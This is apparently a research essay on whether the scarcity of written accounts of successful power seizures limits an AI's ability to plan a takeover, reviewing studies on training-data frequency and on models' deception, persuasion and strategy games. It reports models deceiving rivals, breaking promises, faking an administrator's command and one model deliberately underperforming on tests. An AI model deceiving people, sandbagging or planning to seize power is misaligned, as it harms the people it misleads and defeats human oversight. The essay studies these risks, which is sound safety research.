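Nobody seems to have published a direct count of detailed descriptions of successful power seizures in a training corpus, or compared such a count with one for deception. Developers of the most capable models generally keep their corpora secret, but researchers could count in open ones such as Dolma and the Pile.

Reading a random sample of documents would turn up examples of deception but probably no detailed account of a power seizure. If 1% of documents contained a clear example of deception, a sample of 10,000 would include about 100. If only one document in ten million contained a detailed account of a power seizure, a random sample of a million would have about a 90% chance of containing none.

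Researchers would have to search for power seizures by name. They could use the coup datasets to compile a list of leaders, places and dates, add revolutions and conquests, and retrieve every passage that mentions them. Human readers, perhaps with a language model's help, would then judge whether each passage describes a success and whether it explains the plotters' decisions. They would also need to record duplicates separately, because a thousand copies of one memoir give a model no more variety than a single copy.

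Any search would miss some accounts. Researchers could estimate how many by running two independent searches and comparing the results. If the first finds *a* accounts, the second finds *b*, and *c* appear in both, the total is roughly *ab/c*. For example, if the searches found 400 and 300 accounts with 120 in common, there would be about 1,000 in all. The estimate would be too low if both searches favoured famous cases, as they probably would. Researchers could check for this by choosing obscure accounts they know are in the corpus and seeing how many the searches find.

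## How a model's skill depends on how often its training text shows a task

A model might need thousands of examples of a task or hardly any, so even an exact count of the accounts of power seizures in a corpus wouldn't show whether their scarcity limits what the model can learn. Nobody seems to have measured how many examples a model needs for anything like a coup, but researchers have measured it for trivia, arithmetic, word puzzles and chess. Models generally had to read a fact many times before they could recall it reliably, but they could often learn a method from documents about other problems. The scarcity argument is therefore stronger if planning a power seizure is mostly like recalling facts than if it is mostly like applying a method.

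### Remembering facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared how often a fact appears in a model's pretraining text with how accurately the model answers questions about it. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For a question about which city Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

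The largest version of BLOOM, an open model, has 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It answered 25% of the questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On average, accuracy therefore rose by roughly ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents.

People who had the relevant article in front of them did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained one model on a large corpus and another on the same corpus without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. The removed documents made up about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few.

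Larger models remembered more rare facts, but recall improved slowly with size. On the 2022 trend, BLOOM would have needed more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as it had, to match people on questions about rare facts. A trend extended that far isn't reliable, and developers have since improved models in other ways. But Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, report that models still fail on rarely mentioned knowledge, even though larger ones do better on average.

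Putting the relevant Wikipedia passage in the prompt worked much better, and models no longer did worse on rare facts.

A plotter also needs facts, such as which unit guards the presidential palace. An AI agent that can search the web doesn't need to have memorized published facts. More training text wouldn't help with unpublished ones, such as a particular colonel's private loyalties. Rarity in the training text matters most for facts that exist in writing but that the model doesn't know to look for.

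Kandpal and colleagues also found that the five corpora in their study, though collected by different groups, contained much the same facts in much the same proportions. When they ranked the trivia questions by the number of relevant documents, the correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Models from different developers may therefore have similar gaps in knowledge, which would make their errors about a coup's chances of success more alike.

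### Applying a rule to unfamiliar cases

Facts are an easy case for the scarcity argument because nobody can work out Dante's birthplace by reasoning alone. Multiplication is a better test because someone who knows the method can multiply any two numbers.

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model with a public training corpus. They ranked numbers below 100 by how often they appear in that corpus, then showed the model two solved examples and asked it to multiply each number by numbers from 1 to 50. The model was right 35.9% of the time overall. It was 77.6 percentage points more accurate on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the least common tenth, although even the least common numbers appeared millions of times.

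Some of this gap probably arises because some numbers are harder to multiply, since small and round numbers are both common in writing and easy to multiply. But 23 is not much harder to multiply than 24, yet the model's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points. The gap was very small on a much simpler task, converting decades to years, where the model only had to add a zero. After eight examples, the model was almost always right on this task.

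In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues controlled for difficulty by pairing tasks that are about equally complicated but not equally common. One task was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Writers mostly use shifts of 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide text such as spoilers. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on some of the pairs.

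| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Forming a word from a list of words | First letter of each | 76% | Second letter of each | 3% |
| Calculating a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sorting numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

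The common formula appears all over the web because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. The last row is a useful check because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 was about equally good at both.

GPT-4 also scored 82% with a shift of 1. A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 would have no trouble with a shift of 2, but GPT-4 almost always failed at it. This supports the more doubtful half of the scarcity argument's first step, that a model stays unskilled without enough examples. GPT-4's training text presumably included plenty of explanations of how shift ciphers work, but the model still couldn't apply the rule with a less familiar number.

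Most of this weakness disappeared in o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model formed words from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9%. Its scores on the other pairs were similarly close.

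But the effect reappeared on harder problems. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, so that sorting required comparing later letters, o1-preview was substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded the common cipher more accurately than the rare one when the hidden message was an unlikely sequence of words. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 92% for the most predictable messages to 47% for the least predictable.

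The model also wrote much more hidden reasoning for the rare cipher and the second-letter task than for the common versions of those tasks, even though its accuracy was nearly identical. It could apparently make up for unfamiliarity by working longer, which would help an AI with days to plan a takeover.

These results are from 2024, and much stronger reasoning models have appeared since, so the effect may well be smaller now. It is also harder to detect, because a model that gets everything right on both the common and the rare version of a task shows no gap. Planning a power seizure is far harder than sorting words, so a perfect score on simple but unusual puzzles wouldn't show that rarity has stopped mattering.

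### Tracing which documents a model uses

Accuracy scores show that frequency matters, but they don't show whether a model looks up stored answers or learns a method and applies it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to find out in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* by tracing answers back to particular training documents.

The study used two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of five million documents from the models' pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple maths problems, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line between two points.

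The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer changed. Nobody can afford to do that five million times, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called an influence function:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers, L for its prediction penalty on document x, and f for the log-probability it gives to the answer. ∇ is the direction of change in θ that would raise a quantity fastest. H describes how the total penalty curves around the trained model, which is needed to estimate how far the model would move if the document counted for slightly more. Roughly, a document has a large positive influence if learning from it also makes the model more likely to give that answer.

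As a check, the researchers removed high-influence documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

For the smaller Cohere model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found answers to reasoning steps elsewhere in the sample, outside the top 500, so the models had trained on those answers but didn't rely on them much.

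The influential documents more often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics explaining how to calculate a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, while a document that helped with one factual question usually didn't help with other factual questions.

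This supports the view that a model can learn to plan a takeover from writing about other subjects. If a model learns methods, it doesn't need to have read about the exact case it faces. It could learn how to test an ally's loyalty from documents about other alliances, just as the Cohere models learned to calculate a slope from documents with different numbers.

The evidence doesn't fully support that reply, however. Documents that helped with one type of maths generally didn't help with another, so the experiment shows a method carrying over to new numbers but not to a new kind of problem. Going from company mergers to a coup is a much bigger step than going from one type of maths to another. Computer code may be a partial exception, because it was unusually influential for all the types of reasoning tested. Ruis and colleagues ask whether some kinds of text teach several tasks at once,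 but they leave the question open.

Ruis and colleagues also acknowledge an opposite interpretation, that the models may have relied on rare documents missing from the sample of five million. They think this unlikely, partly because the influential documents were so obviously relevant and partly because simple subtraction is a common subject. This possibility would be harder to rule out for an obscure subject.

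The findings are compatible with GPT-J's trouble with uncommon numbers. Ruis and colleagues chose types of question that their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, so they mostly studied models succeeding. A model can use a general method and still make more mistakes when it applies that method to unfamiliar material.

### A chess program better than its teachers

A model that learns from people who are bad at something might seem unable to surpass them. This matters because about half of coup attempts fail, and even successful plotters may have been lucky.

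Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the idea with chess. They trained small models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. They didn't give the models the rules or the players' ratings. The three models were trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively.

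The first two models played at a level of around 1,500. That is high enough for the model trained on games by players rated 1,000 or lower to win more than 90% of the points against the best of those players. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass the best players it learned from.

Copying alone can't produce this result, for a simple reason. Suppose k players each choose moves in their own way, and player i gets an average result of R(fᵢ). A perfect imitator of the whole group chooses moves in the same proportions as the group, so its average result is

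[R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] / k

An average can't exceed its largest term, so the imitator can't beat the best player. Changing how the model chooses can get around this limit. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable option. At a temperature of 1 it chooses in the proportions it learned, and near zero it almost always picks the most probable option.

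Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time, and the other 60% is spread over a dozen mistakes. An exact imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always plays the players' most common move finds it every time, because no single mistake is as common. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gain came from a few positions, probably those where a blunder would have decided the game.

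The vote works only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, a model at low temperature makes it every time. Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to improve because its players' mistakes varied too little. A player rated 1,000 may play like a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but random errors don't account for the gap between a 1,500 player and a 2,000 player. The data fit this explanation, since players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit went up.

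Human writing about deception comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It describes many liars who make many different mistakes, so a model might learn to lie better than most of them. Writing about coups fits the conditions less well. There are a few hundred successful coups, each in different circumstances, and plotters may share the same errors, such as overestimating how many officers will join them. On this evidence, the scarcity argument seems right that a model can learn to deceive more easily than it can learn to seize power.

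The paper does not support the more alarming idea that a model could find strategies no human would think of, and Zhang and colleagues warn against reading it that way because their models only removed errors. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this error removal "skill denoising" and distinguish it from "skill selection" and "skill generalization". They tested all three using simulated experts with different knowledge, and found that several kinds of variety in the data helped a model surpass the experts. A model that learned coup planning from managers, generals and diplomats would need skill generalization, and a chess program that avoids blunders is poor evidence that a model can do that.

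### Removing a subject on purpose

Researchers can also study missing text by removing it deliberately. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text related to biological weapons. They wanted to know whether developers could release a model publicly without people being able to restore dangerous knowledge to it.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full corpus and some on a filtered one. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with the subject. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, including a lot of harmless biology. In a less strict version, a second program kept some of the harmless documents for the final stage of training.

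The filtered models did much worse on questions about the subject. They scored no better than chance on a version of the test that made them assess each possible answer separately. Ordinary multiple-choice questions were less informative, because a model can guess the answer from the wording. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

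The filter did no noticeable damage to the models' knowledge outside biology. They could still answer questions about law or history, complete everyday stories and make sense of long passages. Attempts to restore the missing knowledge largely failed, even after further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text.

But much of the ability returned when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. The models could still use facts that they had lost through filtering, much as Kandpal's models could handle rare facts when given the right paragraph.

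This experiment seems to support the scarcity argument. Removing text about a subject left a lasting weakness that general intelligence didn't make up for, at least in models of this size. But the natural gap in writing about successful power seizures differs from this removal in several ways, some of which strengthen the argument and some of which weaken it.

The natural scarcity of successful power seizures leaves a much narrower gap in the training text than deliberate filtering would. A filter that treated coups as O'Brien and colleagues treated biological weapons would remove any document with two suspicious words, such as "army" and "overthrow", including a good deal of military history, political news and Shakespeare. A normal corpus keeps all of this, so a model might still learn to plan from it.

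The test also measured knowledge of facts. A model can't deduce which mutation made a virus spread between ferrets if it has never read the result, but it might deduce that a plot needs to involve few people, because that follows from general knowledge about secrets. Filtering should therefore reduce factual knowledge more than planning skill, but *Deep Ignorance* didn't test planning.

In another way, the natural gap is worse. O'Brien and colleagues could restore the missing information because they had the documents. An AI planning a coup could first read Luttwak's handbook or Singh's interviews, but no document describes how somebody took over the world.

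### Models that know nothing after a certain date

A model trained only on text from before a given year has this harder kind of gap. Its training text can include the work that led up to a later idea, but not the idea itself. If a model trained only on text written before 1905 worked out special relativity, which Einstein published that year, it could not have copied the answer. That would be strong evidence that a model can produce something new without having seen examples of it.

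Researchers have started to build models of this kind. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, which was trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. The goal was a model that would write like people of the period, and the paper concludes that training only on period text is the only way to guarantee that no later ideas get in. However, GPT-1914 is tiny by modern standards, and its writing is less fluent and coherent than real period texts. The study leaves open whether such a model could ever reason as well as one trained on the modern web.

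Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is also difficult. A scan of an old novel may include a modern introduction, and a date in a library catalogue may be wrong. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by testing its own model and several others trained on historical text on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A model that can recall events from after its cutoff was probably trained on later text. The models were worse at predicting descriptions of events after their cutoffs, as one would expect if the training texts were mostly dated correctly. Even so, a single leaked encyclopedia article could spoil a test of whether a model had discovered relativity.

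*SciTBERT* (2026) applies the idea to recent science, with a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025. Each model learned only from papers, patents and web text available by the end of its year. Each also has its own program for splitting text into word fragments, because a shared one could reveal which terms later became common. The models fill in missing words and don't write essays or plans, but researchers could still test whether the 2015 model already links two ideas that scientists first combined in 2018.

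No model trained only on text from before a strict cutoff date seems to have convincingly reached a major later idea yet. That isn't strong evidence for the scarcity argument, because these historical models are so small. If GPT-1914 failed to invent relativity, that could mean models can't go beyond their training text, or just that GPT-1914 isn't very capable. The surviving text from before 1914 may also be too limited to train a model as capable as current ones.

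*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) takes a theoretical approach, using facts that appear only once in the training data, which it calls monofacts, to characterize a model's capacity for discovery. It builds on the Good–Turing estimate, a method of estimating how much a sample has missed. If n₁ of the things observed in a sample of N observations appear exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be new is about n₁/N. For example, if 200 out of 1,000 statements in a sample of text occur only once, about 20% of further statements should be new.

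In this theory, true discoveries lie on a small frontier of plausible guesses, with a vast number of false statements beyond it. The frontier doesn't cleanly separate discoveries from hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A model that suggests new discoveries will therefore also hallucinate.

Scientists can tolerate an AI whose suggestions mostly fail because they can test them. A plotter who gets 50 original plans from an AI, two of which would work, has no safe way to find out which two.

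### An explanation that fits everything

When a model does something bad, people often say that it was only imitating its training data. One researcher, who had found Claude 3 Opus deliberately underperforming on tests, objected that someone could find a source for almost any behaviour after the fact, because human writing includes liars, hackers, ambitious politicians and stories about an AI that turns the universe into paperclips. The explanation also didn't address the most puzzling part of the results, which was that GPT-4 and other models hadn't done the same thing, though they had presumably been trained on similar text.

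Another participant in the discussion replied that language models learn by imitation, so the claim that a model could learn dishonesty from its training text needs no more proof than the claim that it could learn French from a lot of French text. This person predicted that, before developers train a model to behave well, it should show good, bad and strange behaviour in roughly the same proportions as people do on the internet. It would seldom try to make paperclips, because nearly everyone who mentions that goal treats it as a bad one.

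The reply is convincing about where a model's abilities could come from, but the objection is right about what counts as evidence. "It was in the training data" is informative only if it rules out some other outcome. The scarcity argument does better than most explanations because it predicts that models will be bad at planning takeovers. Its defenders could still make it impossible to refute by saying, after any skilful plan, that the corpus must have contained enough relevant accounts. To avoid that, they would have to say in advance which texts count and how large a weakness they expect.

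Researchers could do this with a pair of tasks like McCoy's. In a simulation, a model would have to win over a divided group of people whose loyalties it can't see. In one version the people would be directors who might replace a chief executive, and in the other they would be officers who might replace a king. The rules and the number of people would be the same, so any difference in results would come from the setting. If the scarcity argument is right, models will do better with the directors than with the officers, and this gap will persist as models improve. Researchers would need to make sure that models weren't failing because they refused to help with a coup.

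Giving coups and boardroom disputes identical rules would leave out whatever makes real coups different, so a second experiment could vary the training text instead. Researchers could train several small models on the same basic corpus, adding detailed accounts of power seizures for one model and an equal amount of writing about wars, elections and lawsuits for another. Setting the added text in an invented society with its own history would let them do this without making a capable model more dangerous. If the scarcity argument is right, the accounts of seizures should improve a model's planning in a new seizure much more than the other writing does. If a model can put the skill together from other sources, the two additions should help about equally.

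## How the same models do at deception and at long strategy games

If the scarcity argument is right, a model should be better at deceiving people than at winning long contests for power. Nobody seems to have measured both skills in the same models on a single scale, but several studies compare AI with people at one or the other. AI has out-persuaded world-class debaters in text conversations, while the best models did about as well at a strategy game as students and staff from one university. These results are consistent with the argument, although the debaters were experts in their field and the game players weren't.

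### Simple tricks and expert persuasion

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, July 2023) tested ten models on short puzzles about tricking someone. In one, a burglar asks which of two rooms holds an expensive object. The prompt tells the model where the object is and that it wants to prevent the theft. The model then has to point to a room. GPT-4 pointed to the room without the object 98% of the time. In a similar puzzle about putting a misleading label on a box, it chose the deceptive option every time. GPT-2 XL, a much older model, chose deception about half the time, the rate expected from guessing.

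Hagendorff wrote the original puzzles by hand so that models couldn't have memorized them. GPT-4's answers show that it understood how to plant a false belief, but not that it could fool a real person, because the puzzles offered only two options, the prompt supplied the goal, and the burglar never asked a second question.

The evidence about persuasion is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

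The researchers gave the debaters every advantage they could. All 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
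|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

Most of the AI's advantage came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

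In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence.

Persuading someone isn't the same as deceiving them, and the AI wasn't told to lie. But people were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (correlation 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with opinion change as accurate ones. An AI that invented facts on purpose would probably have been about as persuasive.

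Deceptive skill also includes keeping people deceived, and the evidence that AI can do this is weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to almost nothing. An AI that kept talking to the same person might have a more lasting influence, but these experiments didn't test that.

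### A conquest game with private deals

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a strategy game in which lying can be useful but isn't enough to win. It is a variant of the board game Risk, with four players fighting over 12 territories. Each player has a secret objective of controlling two particular regions, and the first to succeed wins. Players can see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private negotiation with a rival, but promises aren't binding. Players can also send troops to strengthen a rival.

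Forty people from the University of California, Berkeley, played 82 games, each against three AI opponents drawn from six Google, OpenAI and xAI models of varying strength. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with AI in the human player's place. Four equally good players would each win 25% of games.

| Player | Games won | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
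| People | 41.5% | 73.5% | 65.4% |
| Average of the six models | 22.0% | 94.0% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 96.0% | 77.7% |

The difference in wins between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be due to chance. People bargained harder than the models and promised troops to a rival in about 6% of deals, compared with 38% for the average model. They also kept fewer promises than Gemini. The abstract of *Cooperate to Compete* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports the difference in promise-keeping only between the best-performing people and the best model.

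To find out whether deception helped, O'Neill and colleagues told the tested player to deceive its rivals when necessary. A separate model that read the player's private reasoning judged it deceptive in 83% of negotiations, up from 21%, and the player's wins over 162 games rose from 36 to 53. Deception helped hardly more than ordinary bargaining, since wins also rose to 50 when the player was told to demand better terms, and to 50 when it was told to seek more troops from rivals.

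It also helped against opponents that accepted nearly every deal. The researchers didn't test the deceptive player against people, who walked away from about a quarter of their negotiations.

The games with a human player lasted only about seven rounds on average, although O'Neill and colleagues describe the game as long-horizon. Seven rounds is long enough for an alliance to form and collapse, but it doesn't require a player to keep a plan going for months.

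### Diplomacy with and without special training

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game set in Europe before the First World War. Players negotiate, write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. A player needs 18 of the 34 supply centres to win, which usually means cooperating with neighbours and later turning on them.

In 2022, Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy by combining a fairly small language model with a separate planning program. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis that attributed Cicero's success mainly to its strategy, not its communication. The scarcity argument predicts the opposite, that AI would be better at communication than at strategy. But Meta built and trained Cicero specifically for Diplomacy, so its success is weak evidence about what a general language model learns from text.

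Duffy and colleagues (AAAI-26) tested general models with no special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a much smaller model. The score combined how long France survived, how many supply centres it held and how early it won. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 did best. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. All the opponents were weak models, so a high score doesn't show that a model would beat a good human player.

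The researchers also used GPT-4o to check whether four of the models kept their promises. Kimi-K2, one of the two best players, had the highest rate of broken promises of the four, at about 51%. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke about 35%. Some broken promises may have been mistakes, because the researchers also counted failures to act.

But o3 did just as well while staying on good terms with the other players. When Duffy and colleagues removed negotiation from the game, o3 clearly beat Kimi-K2. They suspect that friendly relations had partly held o3 back in the ordinary game by making it reluctant to attack its allies.

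In another experiment, every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had to win them over using a particular method. Lying improved another player's attitude 11% of the time. Faking a command from an administrator worked 31% of the time, while appeals to reason, fairness and empathy did very little. All the targets were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, so this is evidence about AI fooling other AIs rather than people.

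The models often wasted turns in Diplomacy by ordering their units to stay where they were. Duffy and colleagues thought this might be because the models had seen too little Diplomacy strategy in training. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to insist on attacking, Devstral-Small's wins as France rose from 3 games out of 10 to 9 out of 10. A difference that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

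If scarcity did cause the passivity, a better prompt overcame much of it. But the people who wrote that prompt could find out what instructions worked by replaying the game, which isn't possible with a coup.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Nuclear war may be the closest parallel to an AI takeover, because strategists have written a lot about it but it has almost never happened. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945, but no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so a model that plans well in a nuclear crisis can't be copying successful examples.

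In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action had changed knew it was an accident.

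Each model also played itself once. The table shows the other 18 games.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Payne emphasizes how much the deadline changed the results, but the samples are small. For both Claude and GPT-5.2, a change at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the games were independent. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without.

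The models often reasoned well about their opponents but failed to act on that reasoning. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 recognized that its restraint could invite further aggression, but it stayed restrained and lost. Gemini noticed that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real attack, but predicted that no attack would come. With one turn left in another game, Claude was close to total victory and thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

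It is harder to say whether the winners acted well, because every game had to have a winner and no people played for comparison. The models' play may have been reasonable under those rules, but it was extremely reckless by the standards of real governments. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

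The models also repeated ideas they had read, such as escalation ladders and the advantages of seeming irrational, which the Cold War strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling made famous. Payne thinks the models worked out much of this logic from the situation. But his prompts mentioned "escalation control", described one leader as unpredictable and, in some scenarios, warned that the opportunity might not come again. The models' remarks about unpredictability and limited time to act may therefore come as much from the prompts as from strategic insight.

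Claude's use of deception is better evidence of strategic skill. In minor confrontations, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. At the middle levels of escalation, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adapt despite having a record of its past moves. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only about half the time. Its opponents trusted it least, and it won the fewest games. Being reliable until a lie mattered seems to have worked better than being unreliable throughout, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

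Payne offers several possible reasons why the models used tactical nuclear weapons so readily. One is that their training data included work by Cold War strategists who treated such weapons as usable. If so, a model may fill gaps in the historical record with untested theories. An AI planning a takeover could make the same mistake with published takeover scenarios.

### What these games leave out

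Like chess, these games have fixed rules and a clear result. The players know who their rivals are and choose from a list of legal moves, but someone plotting a coup has to work out which moves are possible.

Armies in Risk and Diplomacy never refuse an order or join the other side, as soldiers may in a coup. The games therefore test how well a model deals with rival leaders, but not whether it could get soldiers or officials to follow it.

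Another problem is that a model may already know Diplomacy's standard openings and common betrayals, because people have discussed the game online for decades. Duffy and colleagues argue that a game this open-ended is hard to memorize. That is true of whole games, but a model could still remember general advice.

Imran acknowledges the same problem in a small study of Coup, a card game in which players bluff about which cards they hold. The models' training text included the rules of Coup, and Imran suggests that a newly invented deception game would be a better test. Across 53 games between six models, those that reasoned at length usually did better, and every model bluffed at times. Claude Opus 4 bluffed poorly and never got away with it when the players could talk.

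*Cooperate to Compete* has a new map, invented place names, secret objectives and a new rule about sending troops to rivals. O'Neill and colleagues chose the names partly to limit what models could recall. However, they told the models in the prompt that the game was a variant of Risk. They also didn't compare the results with ordinary Risk, so it isn't clear how much the models relied on what they already knew.

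Duffy and colleagues cite one result suggesting that strategic skill transfers. In 2023, Gandhi and colleagues found that models could apply strategic reasoning to new kinds of games after seeing a few worked examples, without further training.

A more direct test would have the same models play ordinary Diplomacy and a disguised version with a new map, new names and a few changed rules. If the models mostly relied on memory, they would do much worse in the disguised version. People would have to play both versions too, in case the new one was harder. One of the changed rules could let armies switch sides, which would make the game more like a coup.

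### How large the gap is

The tests of GPT-4 provide the most direct comparison of the two skills in one model. GPT-4 almost always chose the deceptive option in Hagendorff's puzzles. Yet in GameBench, a 2024 set of strategy games that Duffy and colleagues describe, no model matched human players, and GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play. Much of the apparent gap must come from the difference in difficulty, since choosing between two rooms, as the puzzles require, is far easier than playing a whole game.

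Comparisons with people give a better idea of the gap in newer models, and suggest that AI is at an expert level in persuasion but an amateur level in strategy. AI clearly beat elite debaters at persuasion, but partly because it could write so quickly, which doesn't help in a game where everyone waits for each turn. The slowed-down AI, which is the fairer comparison, tied with the coached debaters. In the conquest game, the best models were only about as good as people who had just learned it.

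Even that comparison is rough, and the true gap could be larger or smaller than it appears. The two studies used different models, and persuasion is only part of deception. *Cooperate to Compete* had no expert players because the game was new. Experienced Risk or Diplomacy players might have beaten the best models easily, or done no better than the students.

It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. Models have improved at strategy since GameBench, where none matched people, but later tests used different games and human players. METR's time horizons have also grown quickly, though mostly on technical work. Models have become more persuasive over the same period. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were, on average, no more persuasive than people. A very persuasive model that is weak at strategy might get capable people to plan for it.

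*Cooperate to Compete* tested two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. The version that reasons before it acts was about as strong as the human players, while the version that doesn't was weaker. The two probably learned from much the same text. If so, a shortage of written examples can't explain the difference between them, which suggests that training text isn't the only limit on models' strategic ability.
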